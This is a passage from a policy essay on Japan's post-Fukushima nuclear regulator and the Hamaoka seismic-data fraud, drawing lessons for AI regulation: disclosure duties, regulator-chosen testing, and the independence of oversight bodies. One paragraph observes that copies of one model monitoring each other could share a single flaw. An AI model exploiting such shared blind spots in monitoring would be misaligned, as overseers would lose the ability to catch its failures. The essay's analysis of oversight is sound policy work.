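Good companies may not stay good, either. Acton and Hibbs praise two more utilities. Japan Atomic Power was protecting the pumps at Tokai-2 when the tsunami came. Chubu Electric had strengthened its Hamaoka plant against earthquakes before 2006, although the rules did not require it. Both companies later gave false or altered data to the new regulator.

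### The new regulator

The prime minister appoints the chair and four commissioners of NISA's successor, the NRA, with parliament's consent. The NRA belongs to the Ministry of the Environment, so unlike NISA, it doesn't share a minister with the officials who promote nuclear power. New rules in July 2013 introduced back-fitting. Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended* explains that the NRA can also order a company to report to it and can inspect headquarters as well as plants, with penalties for refusal.

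In *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance*, the political scientist Florentine Koppenborg concludes that the reform worked but raised costs. Koppenborg writes that the NRA resisted capture by the industry and instead regulated it from the top down. Costs rose because utilities had to pay for more safety equipment, and because wider emergency planning brought more communities into the dispute over each plant and opponents took the restarts to court. The added cost split the "nuclear village," the alliance of companies and officials behind nuclear power.

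The NRA's decisions support the claim that industry has not captured it. In 2013 it banned the operation of Monju, a prototype reactor, and later refused to lift the ban, according to the University of Chicago's *Featured Topics* page. In 2021 it halted its review of the Tsuruga 2 reactor because Japan Atomic Power had altered geological data, making a fault under the site look less active, according to Japan Today's *Watchdog halts Tsuruga nuclear safety assessment after data tampering* (2021). In November 2024 it rejected the reactor's restart, the first time it had refused one. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, 15 had resumed operation by September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

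Kurokawa and Ninomiya call the changes "cosmetic" and say that the NRA has not shown enough independence or transparency. They also fault parliament for doing little to supervise the new agency. They have a point about inspections, since an IAEA mission in January 2016 found that the NRA's inspectors could not react quickly or go wherever they wanted. But "cosmetic" is hard to reconcile with their own count of four reactors operating when they wrote.

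Suzuki makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the NRA turned independence into "isolation." To avoid any suspicion of capture, it talked to utilities only in public, where they could hardly ask for a more sensible rule. Suzuki calls the result "homework" regulation, in which the NRA sets detailed requirements, the company completes them, and everyone treats compliance as proof of safety. That risks creating a new safety myth, because no regulator can think of every danger. Suzuki would rather have the NRA set objectives, let companies work out how to meet them, and talk with them more. George Apostolakis, a former commissioner of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told Suzuki's investigation that the NRA's demands were "really killing the industry."

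The NRA's first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, defended the public meetings by saying that companies "couldn't say anything peculiar" in front of an audience. The Hamaoka case suggests he was too optimistic.

### False data at Hamaoka

The Hamaoka nuclear plant is on the coast about 200 kilometers west of Tokyo, in the area where seismologists expect a great earthquake. All its reactors have been shut down since 2011. To restart units 3 and 4, Chubu Electric had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience.

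| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By about 2012 | Staff begin falsifying earthquake data |
| 2014–2015 | Chubu applies to the NRA for review of the two reactors |
| 2019 and 2021 | Whistleblowers inside the company object, and senior management dismisses their concerns |
| 2023 | NRA broadly approves the estimate of maximum shaking |
| February 2025 | A whistleblower's report reaches the NRA |
| May 2025 | NRA starts questioning the company |
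| December 2025 | NRA suspends the review |
| January 2026 | Chubu admits the problem in public |
| September 2026 | Outside lawyers confirm the fraud, and Chubu says it will withdraw its applications |

Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and used the one closest to the average. Its staff had first picked a set that suited the company, then chosen 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Outside lawyers found misconduct of this kind in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. Chubu had a contractor select from more than 1,000 candidates, and in some cases nearly 30,000, Nuclear Engineering International reports. After the NRA began asking questions, Chubu rewrote data behind 69 of the assessments.

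Someone who checked only the 20 waves would have found no errors in the arithmetic. Suppose the strength of the simulated shaking follows a bell curve. Out of 1,000 waves, about 160 will be at least one standard deviation weaker than the mean, so a company could easily pick 20 whose average is that low. A random set of 20 would average that low only about four times in a million. A regulator that ran 20 simulations of its own would therefore very probably have noticed the difference. NISA's failure to check TEPCO's tsunami calculations was the same kind of lapse.

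Independence seems to have affected how the NRA responded more than what it could detect. Once it knew about the fraud, it responded severely, suspending the review and inspecting the company. Zhang's (2026) *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* relays Japanese media reports that the NRA's secretariat has since placed the fraud in the most serious of four categories and that a penalty was expected before the end of the year. But the NRA had accepted the false estimate in 2023 and learned the truth only from a whistleblower, who used a reporting system set up under the reactor law, as Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* describes. The NRA's defenders can reply that the licensing system still worked, because the reactors could not run without final approval and so the fraud came out before anyone depended on the numbers.

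Strict regulation may also have added to the temptation to falsify data. Chubu's top managers harshly reprimanded the restart team over the long review, which might have pushed its members into wrongdoing, according to the lawyers' findings in ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). But the falsification began before the company applied, so the long review cannot be the whole explanation.

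The scandal cost Chubu Electric far more money than it cost the people involved. *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026) reports that the company expected a special loss of 380 billion yen. Its president and chairman resigned. According to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026), the former head of its nuclear civil engineering department must return half of two years' salary, and the company asked the retired chairman, who had been president during the misconduct, to return half of six months' pay.

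### What strict regulation costs

Jack Devanney, an engineer who campaigns for cheap nuclear power, thinks it was a mistake to separate safety from promotion. Devanney points out that the United States, France and Japan all built reactors quickly and cheaply while one body was responsible for both. Construction in Japan took less than four years on average. An agency responsible only for safety gets no credit for the electricity a plant would produce and no blame for the harm done by the coal or gas that replaces it. Devanney argues that giving such an agency the final say guarantees stagnation.

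After Japan's reactors stopped, utilities bought fossil fuels instead, electricity prices rose, and people used less power, including for heating. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimate that this caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014, in 21 cities that hold about 28 percent of Japan's population. That is slightly more than the 1,232 deaths they attribute to the evacuation.

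The estimate is a strong argument against closing reactors without counting the consequences, but a weaker one against an independent regulator. Japan's reactors had all stopped within 14 months of the accident, four months before the NRA opened. The NRA is partly responsible for how long they stayed closed, but so are the courts, local opposition, and companies that submitted false data.

Japan is also an awkward example for Devanney, who writes that the Japanese "had it right the first time." The first arrangement ended in three meltdowns and a cleanup that Acton and Hibbs thought might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The industry also lost the public's trust, the main theme of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Trustworthiness of Nuclear Energy Questioned* (2021). Much of the cost of the shutdown should therefore be attributed to the old system. Devanney does recognize that too little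 attention to safety can lead the public to reject a technology altogether.

An independent regulator can be required to consider costs. Devanney's choice between a promoter that regulates itself and a regulator that ignores benefits also leaves out this option. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been separate from the promoters of nuclear power since the 1970s, yet its "backfit rule" makes it weigh costs against benefits before it orders expensive changes to existing plants. Some experts told Acton and Hibbs, however, that the rule discourages safety upgrades.

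France offers Devanney better support. By Devanney's account, it finished separating its nuclear safety authority only in 2006. French regulators had ordered the flood program that followed the Blayais incident several years earlier. Acton and Hibbs use that program to show how far Japan lagged, but it came from a regulator that was not yet fully independent. Formal separation may matter less than whether a regulator is willing to treat one plant's near miss as a problem for every plant.

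### The American orders of 2025

In 2025 the United States began to move the other way. In February President Trump signed an order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, that required independent agencies to submit their significant draft regulations to the White House for review. In May a second order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, told the commission to consider not only safety but also the benefits of nuclear power for the economy and national security. It also required the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 23, 2026. In June Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

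The orders leave the commission outside the Department of Energy, so they do not recreate NISA, but they weaken its independence from a government that wants more reactors. Acton and Hibbs found this kind of independence missing in Japan, along with independence from industry, which they thought might matter more. The orders do nothing to strengthen the commission's independence from industry.

The 18-month limit addresses a real problem, since Chubu waited about nine years for the NRA's broad approval of a single earthquake estimate. But those nine years of review did not uncover the fraud, and a faster review would have needed some other way to find it, such as having the regulator do its own calculations.

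## What does the case imply for AI regulators?

Writers on AI often borrow ideas from nuclear power but seem to have made little or no use of Acton and Hibbs's report. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and does not cite the report. Much of that literature is about weapons, treaties and the early years of the atomic bomb. Only a newer group of studies looks at the safety regulation of power plants, often alongside aviation, medicines or finance.

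*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on Fukushima in discussing liability for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It takes its account of the accident from the researchers Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's nuclear governance had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious problems could persist as long as everyone completed the formal procedures. Kierans and colleagues fear that AI companies will repeat the pattern, especially with models that outside regulators cannot see because companies use them only internally, to speed up their own research. They want NIST, the US standards agency, to add guidance against strategic overlooking to its AI risk management framework, and to have companies document which risks they accept and why.

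This is close to what Acton and Hibbs say about ignored warnings, but it concerns the habits of organizations, not whether Japan had fallen behind other countries. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) mentions the accident, but it is a proposal for overseeing the use of AI inside the nuclear industry. Applying Acton and Hibbs's findings to AI regulators therefore requires inference.

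### Who should oversee AI

Inspectors can check a reactor against its design, but they have no comparable design for current AI systems, whose behavior emerges from training. In *When code isn't law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) still want lawmakers to delegate oversight to an expert agency, the approach that worked in aviation and nuclear power. They think AI will probably need consolidated authority, licensing, mandatory disclosures about training data and modeling, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) and the power to intervene quickly.

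Stuart Russell, one of the three, has also described a conversation with the head of an AI company. According to Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the executive did not expect governments to step in until there was "a Chernobyl-scale disaster," and considered that the best case. Russell advises governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. The campaign group ControlAI proposes turning the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and other countries into independent regulators with the power to enforce safety standards. OpenAI's former safety lead wants model releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning," as Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power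 plants*.

Japan's experience is stronger evidence for the parts of this program that inform regulators than for licensing. Fukushima Daiichi had a license, but NISA never updated it.

Other writers doubt that nuclear power is a good guide at all, including in a 2023 comment published by Chatham House, a London think tank, that questioned nuclear governance as a model for AI. Hatz collects the usual objections: AI is software and hard to monitor, it has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes very fast, and there is no shared view of its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz replies that these differences can make the comparison useful, since it can show which policies would fail. Many of the objections are also aimed at proposals for an international agency like the IAEA, or at comparisons with weapons, so they have less force against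 the narrower idea that a national regulator should check a company's claims about its own product.

Some critics accept the comparison with nuclear power more readily than they trust regulators. Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) that governments have poor incentives for managing AI risks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, puts the responsibility for safety on developers and thinks the fear of AI "is becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The vice president has praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

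This dispute intensified in November 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a law for frontier developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, "speed limits" on AI systems that build their own successors, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Sacks called it "regulatory capture," Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

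Sacks presumably means that a leading company would get rules that suit it and burden its rivals. Fukushima doesn't help much in judging that charge, because Japan's utilities wanted fewer rules and lobbied against new ones. But even a company that sincerely wants regulation may be the wrong one to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that competition and questions whether the industry should police itself.

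Other proposals give private bodies more of the work and keep public regulators as a check. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, considers government regulation essential but wants companies to act sooner, as the nuclear industry did when it "managed to self-regulate." Bhardwaj reasons that AI companies are hostages of one another, because if one is reckless, the others feel they have to follow. Japan's utilities were hostages too, since one company's accident led to the shutdown of every reactor in the country. Their shared interest in avoiding an accident did not make them careful, even when their researchers worked together on the civil engineers' tsunami method.

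Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a company able to cause more damage than it could pay for has too little reason to be careful, because its losses stop at bankruptcy. An insurer that has to pay for the damage would have money at stake, and it can charge more for risky behavior, require precautions or refuse coverage. But insurance also makes the insured company less careful, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's checks outweigh that effect. Trout thinks this could work for AI if the law required catastrophe coverage in a way that led to one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

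Japan's utilities faced unlimited liability for accidents and still neglected the danger, which supports Trout's view that liability alone is too weak for catastrophes. It's less clear that an insurer would have done better, because one that trusted the civil engineers' method would have based its premiums on too small a tsunami.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues for public supervisors, officials who can demand information and have wide discretion over what to do with it. Because such officials can wield power with little accountability, the paper recommends them only where the goal is important enough to justify the risk and no other kind of regulation can achieve it.

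### A warning the company kept to itself

TEPCO kept its 2008 estimate of a 15.7-meter flood from NISA for almost three years. The AI counterpart, by inference, would be a developer that orders more tests instead of telling the regulator when its own tests suggest that a model is dangerous. This finding carries over well because the problem isn't peculiar to reactors. The company had information that the regulator needed and could not easily get elsewhere.

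The wording of a disclosure duty would matter a lot. TEPCO could call its tsunami estimate provisional because it relied on a disputed earthquake forecast, so a duty to report "known dangers" might have let the company wait for the civil engineers' opinion. A duty to report any estimate of a tsunami above a certain height, however doubtful, would not have allowed that wait. Ortega, in a study that Hatz reviews, recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. The Japanese case suggests that the list should also include alarming test results, and that someone other than the developer should write it.

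A duty to report safety problems also needs penalties for breaking it. Brookings, a Washington think tank, noted after Fukushima that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general had found 24 instances of nuclear plants failing to report defective equipment that could endanger safety. The commission had not penalized any operator for this in eight years.

A company's internal experts cannot replace disclosure to outsiders either. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) argues that the teams AI companies dedicate to the public good will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. TEPCO's experience fits this argument, because its affiliate calculated the flood and management set the result aside. At Hamaoka, the truth came out because an insider could report directly to the regulator.

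Confidential reports to a regulator don't allow the outside scrutiny that publication does. Acton and Hibbs wanted countries to open their nuclear programs to such scrutiny, and they thought it impossible to assess properly what China, India and Russia had done about safety since the accident. Some secrecy is easier to justify for AI, because details of a dangerous capability could help people misuse it. But a warning that only the regulator sees is useful only if the regulator can understand it.

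### Checking the company's numbers

Because NISA never checked TEPCO's tsunami studies, it might not have known how to assess the 2008 estimate. An AI regulator would be in the same position if it read developers' test results but could not run its own tests. This comparison is also an inference. It holds in principle, but testing AI systems would be different work from checking tsunami studies.

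Checking safety would be easier for an AI regulator in one way, because an evaluator can test the actual model before its release, whereas nobody can test a power plant against a real tsunami. However, Judge and colleagues point out that nobody can directly analyze such systems or audit them against regulations. A good result shows only how the model behaved in the tests.

Detecting a rare failure could take thousands of tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 uses, at random. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is 0.999^*n*, or about 90 percent for 100 tests. An evaluator would need about 3,000 tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. If people used the model a million times a day, it would fail this way about 1,000 times a day. These estimates assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same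 way in both.

The regulator would also have to choose the tests. Otherwise an AI developer could show it only favorable results, as Chubu Electric did with its earthquake simulations. Under proposals in some studies Hatz reviews, private auditors could examine a company's governance and security while a public body took part directly in the evaluations most critical to safety. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. They would be most useful if they could run tests the company had not chosen and report the results to people outside the company.

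### A safety body inside a promoting ministry

The closest American parallel to NISA's position is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. As at NISA, the people who assess safety answer to people who want the industry to grow.

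The comparison, again an inference, does not hold for regulatory powers. NISA licensed and inspected reactors, whereas American oversight of frontier AI still relies heavily on promises. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord whose commitments are voluntary, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Amodei has asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous training, which implies that the government does not clearly have that power. Moving CAISSI out of the Commerce Department would therefore achieve little unless the center also gained authority over companies.

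A June 2026 presidential order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, divided work on the secure deployment of frontier models among the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Splitting AI oversight among agencies risks the confusion the IAEA found in Japan over who could give orders, although each agency may know things the others do not.

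The European Union's AI Act places binding obligations on the providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," as Kierans and colleagues describe. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others. But the Commission is the EU's executive, not an independent safety agency, so a government can make AI rules binding without making the regulator independent. The French flood program suggests that a regulator that isn't independent can still be effective.

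### Experts from the industry

An AI regulator would probably have even more trouble than NISA in finding independent experts, because private companies dominate AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early years. Without experts from those companies, a regulator might not understand the models, but experts on loan could remain loyal to their employers. Acton and Hibbs accepted that Japan's regulators needed industry experts. This suggests that AI regulators should hire such people permanently instead of borrowing them, and limit how soon they can return to the companies they oversaw.

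Embedded evaluators face a version of this problem. They need to work closely with a company's staff to learn what is going on, but might come to share the staff's assumptions. Their independence depends largely on who appoints and pays them.

Acton and Hibbs's worry about shared blind spots applies less well to AI. NISA and the utilities both believed that a severe accident could not happen. In American AI policy, the head of a leading company warns of serious risks and asks for regulation, while a presidential adviser calls the fear a panic. A government can therefore end up with weak oversight even when the industry has not persuaded it that the product is safe. Making the regulator independent of companies would not fix that, though making it independent of the White House might help.

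### Which standards could an AI company fall behind?

Acton and Hibbs could compare Japan with international guidance and with other countries' plants, so they could say that it lagged. Besides the French and German measures, they point to improvements the United States made to its plants' defenses after the September 11 attacks.

AI regulation has no accepted equivalent of designing a nuclear plant for a flood expected once in ten thousand years. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations sorts models by the computing power used to train them, but does not specify how safe they must be. NIST's framework is voluntary, and Kierans and colleagues think it needs much more specific guidance. Hatz lists unclear safety goals among the special difficulties of regulating AI. Russell has called for acceptable levels of risk, which suggests that governments have yet to agree on them.

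Acton and Hibbs's firmest claim, that known engineering would have saved the plant, is the one that applies least well to AI. Nobody can yet say with the same confidence that a known set of measures would keep a very capable AI system under control. Even redundancy, which OpenAI's former safety lead recommends, works only if the layers fail independently. If a developer used copies of one model to monitor each other, a single flaw might defeat them all, much as one flood reached nearly all of TEPCO's generators.

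Some procedures are more settled. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. A company that signed it and then skipped its audits would fall short of what it and its competitors promised.

A company can also be careless when its whole industry is. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. The same reasoning applies to TEPCO, which had a calculation showing that its site could flood and cheap ways to protect at least some of its backup power. TEPCO would deserve this criticism even if no foreign plant had done better. So would an AI developer that ignored its own alarming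 test results, whether or not anyone had written a standard for the test.

Several parts of Amodei's plan could therefore start before anyone agrees on how safe a model must be. Risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators produce information that regulators could use to develop standards. Blocking a training run or issuing licenses, however, requires someone to decide how much risk is too much. A regulator that took on either job today would have to rely heavily on its own judgment, so its expertise and independence would matter more than if it were only enforcing settled rules.
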